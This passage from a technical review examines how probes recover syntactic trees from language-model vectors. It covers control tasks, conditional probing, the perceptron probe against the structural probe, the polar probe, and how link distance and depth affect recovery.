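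The control function also removes word order. From the FastText vectors of "chef" and "sees", a probe cannot tell whether the chef comes before or after the verb, which in English usually separates subjects from objects. Some of the English gain may therefore come from word order alone. The four smallest gains are in Turkish, Tamil, Finnish and Basque, which mark such roles largely with endings on the noun, and FastText vectors can reflect these endings. (Korean also marks them on the noun, and its gain is among the largest, so this cannot be the whole explanation.)

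### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the theorem in *Conditional probing* but concluded from it that probing should not try to estimate mutual information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, because the definition of mutual information puts no limit on the work needed to break the code, but the plain text is far more useful in practice. Likewise, a system that gave every sentence its own serial number would match BERT in mutual information.

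The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers untrained models, so an untrained model's vectors contain all the information in the text too. Training made that information easier to extract, which is why the probe of Arps and colleagues found far more heads with trained weights than with random ones. If the proof also applies to multilingual BERT, mutual information cannot explain this difference.

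Pimentel and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They granted that BERT might make syntax more easily extractable and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Hewitt and colleagues used a definition from earlier work, called V-information. Choose a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach from R, and the usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without R:

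I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited family, computation can increase usable information. For example, a layer can put a grammatical relation into a form that a linear classifier can extract.

The result depends on the choice of V. Hewitt and colleagues treated this choice as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property, and gave the structural probe as an example. They deliberately did not say which family is correct.

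### Conditional probing

With a limited probe, subtracting a baseline's score can also understate what context adds. The contextual embedding may have lost some easily usable information about the word while gaining information about the sentence, and subtraction sets the loss against the gain. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both vectors. If B is the baseline vector and Perf is the probe's performance, it measures

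Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The first probe gets the two vectors joined end to end. The second gets the baseline vector, with zeros in place of R.

In the chef and flight example, suppose a contextual vector marks only the exceptions. It has one value when "chef" is an object, another when "flight" is a subject, and a neutral value otherwise. Exceptions make up a quarter of the cases, so the vector alone gives 0.25 bits about the label. The noun alone gives 0.19 bits, so the vector's contribution measured by subtraction is only 0.06 bits. Together, the vector and the noun determine the label in every case, so the vector's contribution measured by conditional probing is 0.81 bits.

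Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and RoBERTa with linear classifiers, using each model's layer 0 as the baseline. Here the probe had to name a word's relation to its head from the word's vector alone. The ELMo results, in bits, were:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
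| Relation to the head | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Part-of-speech information drops by a fifth between layers 1 and 2 when measured by subtraction. The drop is half as large with conditional probing, so much of the apparent loss was information that the word alone provides. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information fades in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. Conditional probing also reduces the differences between RoBERTa's layers for relations, but does not eliminate them.

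The comparisons of structural probes with layer 0 all used subtraction. A probe that also had the layer 0 vector could ignore it, so with enough training data it should do at least as well as a probe without it. If the comparisons are off, they therefore probably understate what context adds.

Garg shows that a conditional gain can mislead when the data change. In an experiment with small transformers that combined the results of simulated studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on a new kind of data, but the most that any probe could have gained also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model's share of the possible gain stayed at about 95 per cent, so the drop was not evidence that the model had failed.

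### The neighbouring words

Even a real gain from context need not come from a tree. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, suggested that a contextual embedding may simply store which words stand nearby, leaving the probe to work out the syntax from them. They trained small neural classifiers to predict a neighbouring word from a single vector, at distances of up to three words on either side. The training data had 43,124 examples, and the classifier had to choose among 8,282 words. These are the percentages it got right:

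| Word to predict | ELMo0 | ELMo1 | BERT-base, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 (layer 3) |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 (layer 2) |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 (layer 6) |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 (layer 5) |

These figures may understate the useful information, because a wrong guess that resembles the right word, such as another form of the same verb, would often help a parser just as much. Kunz and Kuhlmann argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first rule out the "context-only hypothesis", which holds that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words.

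A linear map could use information about neighbouring words. On non-contextual embeddings, the structural probe has to shift "the" by the same amount in every sentence. If the vector also records the next word, the map can shift "the" further before "morning", which often has another noun after it, than before "flight". Neighbouring words can even help identify whether "chef" or "store" is the subject of "was". In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word three places before "was" is "to", and in "The chef went home after the store was out of food" it is "after". A layer 0 baseline lacks this information. Proj0 mixes in neighbouring words, but Kunz and Kuhlmann objected that a trained network might store them more efficiently than a random one, so beating Proj0 does not rule out their hypothesis either.

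A classifier that can combine the words in a sentence itself predicts spoken emphasis almost as well without a language model as with one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, predicted how strongly a reader stresses each word, on a three-step scale. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7 per cent of words, compared with 62.9 per cent from the model's embedding layer. But a recurrent classifier that read the whole sentence as a series of random word vectors reached 66.6 per cent, and the same kind of classifier reached only 68.0 per cent with the best language model's vectors.

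The structural probe cannot combine words in this way, since it applies the same linear map to each vector separately. Two findings by Vigneaux and colleagues also suggest that stored neighbours do not fully explain its score. In BERT-base, they recovered trees best from the middle of the eighth layer, where Kunz and Kuhlmann's classifiers were already getting worse at every distance. They also recovered links between a verb and the clause it introduces, as in "I think he needs cookies", about equally well at short and long distances. A tenth of these links span 17 words or more, so neighbours within three words can hardly explain that result. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test distances beyond three words, so a vector might also store relevant words from further away.

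Newer models store information about neighbouring words unevenly. Left-to-right models have no access to later words and can only anticipate them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words) in ordinary text. In all three models tested, accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from token frequencies. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in Llama-2-7b, linear probes can no longer extract earlier tokens from the vector at the end of a name made of several tokens, such as "Star Wars". Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that this vector almost certainly still determines the whole text up to that point.

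Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether contextual embeddings make syntax easier to learn from few examples. BERT's layer 0 beat layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples for naming relations, and up to 512 for telling true head–dependent pairs from false ones. If the relations were already laid out in the contextual vectors, one would expect layer 6 to have its largest advantage when the probe has had little training. A brief look at the errors in naming relations suggested that the layer 0 probes were quicker to learn the easiest ones, such as that between an article and its noun. Vector size also mattered. Joining each ELMo0 vector to a copy of itself added no information, but it put ELMo0 ahead of ELMo1 until the training set exceeded about 2,000 examples. Layer 0's early lead is therefore weak evidence that the deeper layers lack syntax. Contextual embeddings also pull ahead after a few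 thousand examples, and the structural probe normally trains on far more than that.

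## The probe against a parser trained on the same trees

The structural probe trains on the correct trees of all 39,832 sentences in the standard training section of the Penn Treebank. Some of the grammatical knowledge its score reflects may therefore come from this training and not from the language model.

According to the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probing result depends on the kind of probe, how it is trained, the dataset and the baseline, as well as the vectors. To examine the role of training, researchers have given probes a meaningless task to see how much they can learn by themselves. They have also changed only the probe's training goal while keeping the same vectors and trees.

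### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the inputs and possible answers of a linguistic task but made the correct answers random. For parts of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so "flight" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. No language model can have learned these labels from text, but a probe can learn them from examples if it can identify each word from its vector. The probe can only guess the labels of words that did not occur in its training data.

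For dependency links, the real task is to choose each word's head from the words in its sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. If "the" gets the third rule, every "the" in the treebank attaches to the last word of its sentence.

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They argued that a good probe scores high on the real task and low on the control task, because a probe that easily learns random rules could also have learned the real ones without relying much on the model's representations.

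They tested several probes on ELMo1, ELMo's first trained layer. The simplest was a bilinear probe, which scores a possible head by multiplying the two words' vectors with a matrix between them, hⱼᵀAhᵢ. It is a close relative of the structural probe, whose squared distance can be written out as

D(i, j) = |Bhᵢ|² + |Bhⱼ|² − 2 hᵢᵀBᵀBhⱼ

The last term is a bilinear score with BᵀB as its matrix. The other probes were neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the percentages of heads they got right:

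| Probe | Real heads | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(Dropout blanks out a random part of the input during training, here 40 per cent. The paper's text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the plain bilinear probe, but according to its table this is the figure with dropout.)

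The network with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar. Its lead of 3.3 points over the bilinear probe may therefore come from its greater capacity and not from anything in ELMo. Hewitt and Liang also allowed that the lead may arise because ELMo stores some information about trees in a form that a bilinear probe cannot use. Even the bilinear probe learned more than 80 per cent of the random attachments, so a probe can learn a rule for each word without being a deep network.

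Parts of speech gave a better result. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to about 10 per cent or 1 per cent of its size, probes still tagged accurately, but their accuracy on heads dropped considerably. One would expect this if a probe for heads learns more of the task from its training data, though finding heads may also just be harder.

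### What control tasks measure

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks. The word "book" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so context is useless and the best possible solution is a lookup table. Suppose 5 per cent of the words in the test set are new, and the most common tag is right for a fifth of those. A table that returns the stored tag for known words and the most common tag for new ones gets 96 per cent right, with no learned parameters. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. They saw no reason to do so, since memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

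Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with a probe that has no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words and had the model predict that word's part of speech as the next token. Training adjusted only a prefix of 200 artificial vectors in front of the sentence. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

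| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Random: real tags | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

By Hewitt and Liang's measure, the prompting probe is the least selective of the three, with a difference of only 19.8 points on the trained model. But on the random model it barely beat the 12.6 per cent scored by always giving the most common tag, so it evidently learns very little by itself. Its 74.5 per cent on the control task must depend on the trained model, even though GPT-2 cannot have learned the random tags. The other two probes also did worse on the control task when the weights were random.

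Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, probably because some vectors make it easier to tell words apart. Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo fit this. The same kind of linear probe learned 75.7 per cent of the random tags from Proj0, the untrained version of ELMo, 71.2 per cent from ELMo1 and 65.2 per cent from the layer above it. They argued from this difference that a probe on the upper layer relies less on word identity, so its slightly lower tagging accuracy need not mean that the layer contains less information about parts of speech. Li and colleagues' result undermines this use of selectivity, to compare vectors under one kind of probe, less than it undermines the use of selectivity to compare probes.

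Low selectivity is also weak evidence against syntax. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two open language models from the Pythia family. For the depth of a word in the tree and the length of its link to its head, selectivity was negative at every point in both models, but it rose steadily during training. They attributed the negative values to the difficulty of the tasks, because a word's identity is easy to extract and determines the random label, whereas depth and link length depend on the rest of the sentence. The same explanation may apply to the selectivity of −0.7 for heads in ELMo.

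Control tasks remain in common use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes and takes low selectivity to mean only that one cannot tell what the probe used. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in words, avoids the need for them by ensuring that no word appears in both the training and the test data. This would hardly work for parsing, because almost every English sentence contains "of", "the" or "is".

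### Random trees and remembered word pairs

The control task for heads does not suit the structural probe, because the probe's distance from a word to itself is always zero. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained the probe on random trees instead. They used BERT-large and English web sentences, and measured the correlation between true and predicted distances in the same way as DSpr. With real dependency trees, the correlation on new sentences was 0.843. With random trees, it was only 0.242, even on the sentences used for training.

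The structural probe therefore cannot memorize trees sentence by sentence. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspected that even the 0.242 came partly from general properties of trees. For example, if two words are each one link from a third, they must be two links from each other. They also trained a version of the probe that first rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. Its correlation was lower for random trees, at 0.220, but practically unchanged for real trees, which also suggests that the probe's success does not depend on memorizing.

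But random trees give a probe no general rule to learn. A probe too weak to memorize thousands of unrelated trees might still learn from a real treebank that articles attach to nouns. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for this kind of learning, since each word follows a fixed rule. The result for random trees rules out that the probe scores well by memorizing sentences, but it could still do so by learning grammar from the treebank.

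Besides memorising whole sentences or learning general rules, a probe could memorise word pairs, since some pairs, such as "the" and "company", recur often in a treebank. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked how often a probe could answer correctly by looking up the same words in the training data. They studied 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a small classifier gets the vectors of one or two stretches of text and has to name a label. For parts of speech, a lookup could solve 90 to 98 per cent of the test items. For whether two words are linked in the dependency tree, it could solve 42 per cent of the items from English web text and 68 per cent from the Penn Treebank.

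They then removed these items and tested the classifiers on the rest. On most tasks, this revealed a large difference between trained and random models. In naming the relation between two linked words in the Penn Treebank, for example, a linear classifier was right 78.6 per cent of the time with BERT and 33.6 per cent with a randomized BERT. Predicting whether two words are linked was an exception. The linear classifier scored 64.5 per cent with BERT and 63.1 per cent with the randomized version, while a classifier with one hidden layer scored 86.7 per cent with BERT and 80.1 per cent with the randomized version.

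The design of the classifier may explain much of this result, which seems to count against the claim that BERT's vectors contain trees. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors before passing them to the classifier. A linear classifier on an average can only score each word separately and add the scores, so it cannot check whether the words fit together. The structural probe can, because it squares the difference between the vectors. The classifiers also depended little on remembered pairs in this task. Removing the items that a lookup could solve lowered their accuracy by less than 8 per cent of its original value, for both trained and random models.

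### A parser with the same parameters

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the task but changed the training goal. They noted that a "simple" probe usually means one with few parameters. But the structural probe learns trees by fitting every pairwise distance, a method with no precedent in parsing research. They saw no reason for a probe to need its own training method, and compared the structural probe with the perceptron probe, a parser that has the same kind of matrix B but uses an older training method, the structured perceptron.

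During training, the perceptron probe computes the distances between all words of a sentence under the current B, then builds the minimum spanning tree. Write d(i, j) for the plain distance, the square root of D(i, j), and t for the correct tree. The loss for the sentence is

Σ d(i, j) over the links of t − Σ d(i, j) over the links of the minimum spanning tree

No tree has a smaller total than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative. If the minimum spanning tree is the correct tree, the loss is zero.

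In the worked example with "Book me the morning flight", the probe wrongly put "the" closer to "morning" than to "flight". The correct tree and the spanning tree share three of their four links, which cancel out in the loss. The fourth link joins "the" to "flight" in the correct tree, at a plain distance of 1.14, and "the" to "morning" in the spanning tree, at 0.95, so the loss is 0.19. Training moves "the" towards "flight" and away from "morning", and once "flight" is closer, this sentence has no more effect on B. The structural probe would keep adjusting B, because "the" is also slightly too far from "book" and from "me". These pairs are not links in either tree, so their exact distances do not affect the parser's loss.

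If all entries of B are zero, every distance is zero and so is the perceptron loss, although the probe has learned nothing. Halving B also halves the loss without changing any tree. The structural probe cannot lower its loss this way because its targets are fixed numbers such as 1, 2 and 3. The parser's results show that training did not produce an all-zero matrix. However, Hall Maudslay and colleagues used the loss on a separate set of sentences to choose the rank of B, the learning rate and the amount of dropout. For the parser, this might sometimes have favoured a matrix with smaller entries over one that gave better trees, in which case its scores are somewhat too low.

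### Results in nine languages

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT, using Universal Dependencies treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. They left out one-word sentences and sentences of more than 50 words, and cut the larger treebanks to 12,000 sentences, of which 80 per cent were for training. The scores are not comparable with Hewitt and Manning's from 2019, because the treebank, model and layer all differ.

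The parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages, often by a wide margin. In English it led by 11.1 points. But the probe had a higher DSpr in all nine.

The parser has a higher UUAS partly because its training concentrates on the links. A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs but only 19 links, so nine tenths of the distances the structural probe is trained to fit are between unlinked words. The matrix that best fits all the distances may get some links wrong that another matrix would get right.

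The gap might also have been smaller if the comparison had used the structural probe's best layer. In BERT, that layer is usually somewhat past the middle, not the last one. If distances in the last layer match tree distances less closely, using that layer would hurt the structural probe more than the parser, which only requires linked words to be closer together than the alternatives.

### Near and far

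The results on the two scores are opposite because, to get a tree right, the parser only has to put linked words near each other and all other words far apart. It does not need to distinguish words two links apart from words ten links apart.

Take a sentence of four words whose tree is a chain, and suppose the predicted distance is 1 for every link and 2 for every other pair:

| Pair of words | True distance | Predicted distance |
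|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 2 |

The minimum spanning tree is the correct tree, so UUAS is 100 per cent. The rank correlation over the six pairs is only 0.95 (0.93 when averaged word by word, as in DSpr), because the last pair ties with the two above it. Longer sentences have many more ties. For a chain of 21 words, the same coding still gives every link correctly, but DSpr falls to about 0.51.

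This may also be why the parser's DSpr was especially low in Japanese and Arabic. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suspected that the longer sentences in those two treebanks were the cause.

To check this explanation, they built each probe's predicted tree, counted the links between every two words in it, and used these counts in place of the distances between vectors. In the four-word example, this raises the correlation to 1. Across the nine languages, it left an average gap of only 0.0006 between the probes, in favour of the parser. The structural probe's advantage on DSpr therefore came from the raw distances, not from better trees.

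The parser found more correct links than the probe but did not get clearly better distances, possibly because the two scores penalize errors differently. UUAS counts each wrong link once, but a wrong link can change the distance between any word on one side of it and any word on the other. In a sentence of 20 words, attaching an article to the wrong noun affects at most 19 pairs, while attaching a ten-word clause to the wrong verb can affect 100. The parser may have gained mostly on links that affect few pairs, such as those between articles and nouns. Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not report results for separate grammatical relations, so their data cannot confirm this.

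### Which score to prefer

A tree and all the distances between its words determine each other. A probe that is perfect on one score can therefore be perfect on the other, and the choice of score matters only because no probe is perfect.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommended UUAS, which parsing researchers have long used and understand well. UUAS also showed a clear difference between the probes, while DSpr no longer did once both probes' distances came from their trees. They took this to suggest that it is easier to get good distances from a good tree than the reverse. They argued that anyone who proposes a new score has to show what it is good for, and that Hewitt and Manning had not done so for DSpr.

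Hewitt and Manning had reasons for preferring distances, but these supported the probe's design, not its score. Their reviewers had suggested probing for each word's head, as a parser does. Hewitt and Manning replied that their hypothesis was stricter and concerned all pairs of words, so a parser that finds more links does not count against it.

They also pointed out that distances depend less on a treebank's conventions than links do. In "a flight to Houston", Universal Dependencies links "flight" to "Houston" and "Houston" to "to". The older scheme that Hewitt and Manning used links "flight" to "to" and "to" to "Houston". If a model's vectors followed one scheme and the treebank the other, one of these two links would count as wrong. But the distances from "to" and "Houston" to the rest of the sentence would each change by only one, which hardly matters for a word ten links away. UUAS therefore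 partly measures agreement with the annotators on such points, which a probe can learn from its training data.

Which score is better depends on the claim being tested. UUAS, used with the probe that gets the most links right, is a sensible test of whether BERT's vectors contain enough information to recover the links. Hewitt and Manning also claim that distance in the space matches distance in the tree, and testing that requires the raw distances. If the vectors put linked words near each other and all other pairs equally far apart, the parser could recover every tree, but the distances would not match. Neither score is sufficient alone. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024), for instance, argues that UUAS should also take into account how strongly a probe predicts each link.

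A reviewer of the 2020 paper also objected that the parser's training has the tree built in, so the parser can no longer show whether a probe found trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues answered that the structural probe trains on the same trees, expressed as tables of distances. They are right that the information is the same, but the objection still has some force for the raw distances. These could have turned out nothing like the distances in a tree, so a resemblance is informative. The perceptron loss does not test for this resemblance. The structural probe loses this advantage under UUAS, because the spanning-tree algorithm turns any set of distances into a tree.

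### Where the additional links come from

The gain of 11.1 points in English is about twice the 5.5-point difference in the structural probe's UUAS between BERT-large and ELMo1 in 2019, where BERT-large scored higher. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) also changed the probe, replacing its linear map with a non-linear one, and got a higher UUAS from multilingual BERT in all six languages it covers, by 8.4 points in Tamil. A UUAS score therefore depends on both the vectors and the probe, so scores from different probes cannot be used to rank models.

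Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that the parser had identified more syntax in BERT than the structural probe. This assumes that the additional links come from BERT's vectors, but the parser might instead be better at learning regularities of English from the treebank. Training both probes on non-contextual embeddings as well would test this, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not include such a baseline. If switching to the parser also raised the UUAS of these embeddings by 11 points, BERT's lead over them would be unchanged, and we could infer nothing from the gain about what BERT adds. If their score did not change, the additional links would have to come from context.

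Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers shows that a more accurate probe can narrow a model's lead over a baseline. When they replaced the bilinear probe with a network with one hidden layer, accuracy on heads rose from 89.7 to 92.5 per cent for ELMo1 and from 79.9 to 86.5 per cent for the untrained Proj0. ELMo1's lead therefore shrank from 9.8 to 6.0 points. But the parser changes the training goal rather than adding a hidden layer, so it may not have the same effect.

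*Pareto Probing* (2020) also gives evidence that a stronger probe does not remove the difference. It compares the accuracy of probes at different levels of complexity. Non-contextual embeddings did almost as well as contextual ones on easy tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, but contextual embeddings were much better on full dependency parsing.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later trained the parser (the perceptron probe) on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa and on non-contextual baselines. The parser had a higher UUAS with all three models than with the baselines, even on Jabberwocky sentences, so its success does not come only from words, positions and its own training. But they scored the parser on UUAS and the structural probe on DSpr, so their results cannot show whether the parser would still outperform the structural probe after subtracting what each can learn from the baselines.

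## How far nearness and shallow structure explain the scores

UUAS gives every correct link the same weight, and most links are short. A probe can therefore score well even if it misses many of the links that can't be predicted from word order.

### Why an average can hide a shortcut

Nearly half of the links in the Penn Treebank join neighbouring words, which is why the Linear baseline does so well. Collins (1996), in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, counted links in Wall Street Journal text after reducing each simple noun phrase, such as "the morning flight", to its main word. Of the remaining links, 74.2 per cent joined adjacent words, 95.6 per cent spanned at most five positions and 99.0 per cent at most ten. Only 5.9 per cent passed over a verb. The link between "chef" and "was" in "The chef who went to the store was out of food" is one of these, because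 it passes over "went".

Other languages also favour short links. Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2022), in *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances*, found that in all 20 languages they studied, the probability of a link falls with distance, and the rate of that fall changes at four to five words on average. If word order were random, only 10 per cent of the links in a 20-word sentence would join neighbouring words.

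UUAS does not show how a probe's accuracy varies with the distance between linked words. Suppose that half of all links join neighbours, 45 per cent span two to seven positions, and 5 per cent are longer. A probe that recovers 95 per cent of the adjacent links, 77 per cent of the medium ones and 10 per cent of the long ones has a UUAS of 82.7, the same as a probe that recovers 82.7 per cent of the links at every distance.

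### The polar probe

Much of the evidence on distance comes from tests of the structural probe and an extension of it, the polar probe. The structural probe ignores the direction and type of links, so it cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the polar probe to add this information. Like the structural probe, it is a single matrix B, and the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) estimates tree distance, but the direction of this vector also indicates the type of link.

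During training, the probe compares pairs of links. If s and s′ are the differences between the word vectors of two links, the additional error is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − y)²

where y is 1 if both links have the same grammatical relation and 0 otherwise. Links of the same type should therefore point the same way, and links of different types should be at right angles. The full loss is the structural probe's loss plus ten times the average of this error. To name a new link, the probe finds the relation whose average direction lies closest to the link's own, ignoring the sign. The sign then shows which word is the head.

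The polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS. It scored 70.2 per cent on BERT-large, 62.9 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 60.6 per cent on Mistral-7B when a link counted only if its words, direction and relation were all correct. On a language model with random weights, it was no better than chance at telling relations apart.

The 2024 paper also includes a small test with nested sentences, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe's space, the words of the main clause had almost the same positions whether the clause inside it was short or long. This suggested that the probe had found something quite abstract. A later, much larger test by the same group gave less favourable results.

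### Separating distance from depth

In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained both probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. They tested them on other sentences from the treebank and on 80,000 sentences that they generated from a small vocabulary. The generated sentences had three main structures, with one to three levels of nesting:

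- **Prepositional phrases:** "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves."
- **Centre embedding**, where each clause sits inside another: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves."
- **Right branching**, where each clause follows the one before: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves."

One study checked whether the predicted tree contained each correct link. On the treebank sentences, accuracy fell as the linear distance between the linked words or the depth of the head in the tree increased. By depth 10, the probes were no more accurate than the model's untransformed activations.

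Long links also tend to differ from short ones in other ways, so the generated sentences provide a cleaner test. Diego-Simón and colleagues lengthened the link between subject and verb without adding another noun by inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A linear distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure is strict, because if the predicted tree links "mouse" to "quickly" and "quickly" to "moves", the subject–verb link counts as missed even though the two words are only two links apart in that tree. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe, perhaps because learning the types of links makes it rely less on nearness.

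Depth affects accuracy even when distance stays the same. In the innermost clause of a centre-embedded sentence, the subject and verb are always adjacent, yet the probes found the link between them less often as the number of surrounding clauses grew. Raw activations did as well as either probe on these links. Accuracy also fell with depth in right-branching sentences, though it partly recovered in the last clause.

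Distance affects the probes' scores more than depth does when the two conflict. Within a centre-embedded sentence, the deepest clause has the shortest subject–verb link, and the probes did best on that clause. A classifier trained to predict when the probes succeed on treebank sentences also relied mostly on distance and depth.

The probes outperformed linear distance and raw activations overall, and their accuracy hardly depended on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives a word in its context. In the treebank, surprisal had little or no effect. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent. This counts against the idea that the probes succeed mainly where words are easy to predict. Diego-Simón and colleagues expected the probes to cope better with nonsense than with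 long or deep links.

### The keys to the cabinet

A single prepositional phrase can cause the probes to parse a sentence wrongly. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the subject is "keys", but "cabinet" stands right before the verb. Linguists call such a competing noun an attractor. In generated sentences with one prepositional phrase, the polar probe tended to link both nouns to the verb, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. It also had trouble linking the preposition to its noun.

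The table shows how such an error changes the tree, assuming that "to" ends up attached to "keys". The head of the clause is "are", just as "was" is the head in the chef example, although under Universal Dependencies it would be "big".

| Correct link | Link in the mistaken tree |
|---|---|
| the – keys | the – keys |
| keys – are | keys – are |
| are – big | are – big |
| the – cabinet | the – cabinet |
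| keys – cabinet | cabinet – are |
| to – cabinet | keys – to |

The mistaken tree has a UUAS of 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a chain of neighbouring words. It contains the correct subject–verb link, but it also makes "cabinet" look like a second subject.

Hewitt and Manning said tree distance matters because a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any attractor, which could explain how a model chooses between "is" and "are". In the mistaken tree, both nouns are one link from the verb, so tree distance does not favor "keys".

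The polar probe did worse when the attractor matched the subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinets", than when it did not. A mismatch apparently helps the probe rule out the wrong noun, so part of its success may come from number agreement. In earlier studies that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite, however, a matching attractor made language models more confident of the correct verb form, as one would expect when both nouns take the same form. The probe may therefore make an error on such a sentence even when the model does not.

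The probe made more errors when verbs were ungrammatical and when sentences had additional prepositional phrases, which add distance and competing nouns (attractors). People also make more mistakes with competing nouns and ungrammatical verbs. Diego-Simón and colleagues nevertheless called the resemblance to human errors superficial, because the probes failed on such simple sentences.

### Recovery by grammatical relation

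The decline with distance in ordinary text may occur because distance itself makes a link harder to recover, or because the relations with long links are harder for other reasons. To separate these explanations, Vigneaux and colleagues calculated each relation's undirected attachment score by label (UASL), the share of its links that the predicted trees contain. UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of links in each relation.

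They trained structural probes on BERT-base, GPT-2, GPT-J, ModernBERT and DeBERTa (another relative of BERT), using the Penn Treebank. These are some of the relations, with their recovery from BERT-base:

| Relation | Links in training data | 90% of links span at most | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a set phrase ("as well as") | 1,393 | 1 position | among the best |
| "There" in "there is" | 855 | 4 | among the best |
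| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was sold") | 7,448 | 2 | among the best |
| Verb and the clause it introduces ("I think he needs cookies") | 15,297 | 17 | middling |
| Noun and the verb of its relative clause | 7,686 | 9 | below the middle |
| Loosely joined clauses ("I learned my lesson: don't forget…") | 1,643 | 17 | among the worst |
| Main verb and adverbial clause | 6,210 | 17 | among the worst |

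The number of training examples does not explain the ranking. "There" has about half as many links as loosely joined clauses but scores far higher. Adverbial clauses have nearly as many links as passive auxiliaries but are among the lowest-scoring.

Distance explains more. For each relation, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a line to its UASL at distance δ:

UASL(δ) = a + b ln δ

Under this model, every doubling of the distance lowers recovery by the same amount. The model fits links involving negations, auxiliaries and forms of "be" almost perfectly, but it fails for links between verbs and the clauses they introduce, where recovery hardly falls with distance. Nearness therefore strongly influences average recovery, but it does not determine whether a probe can recover a link.

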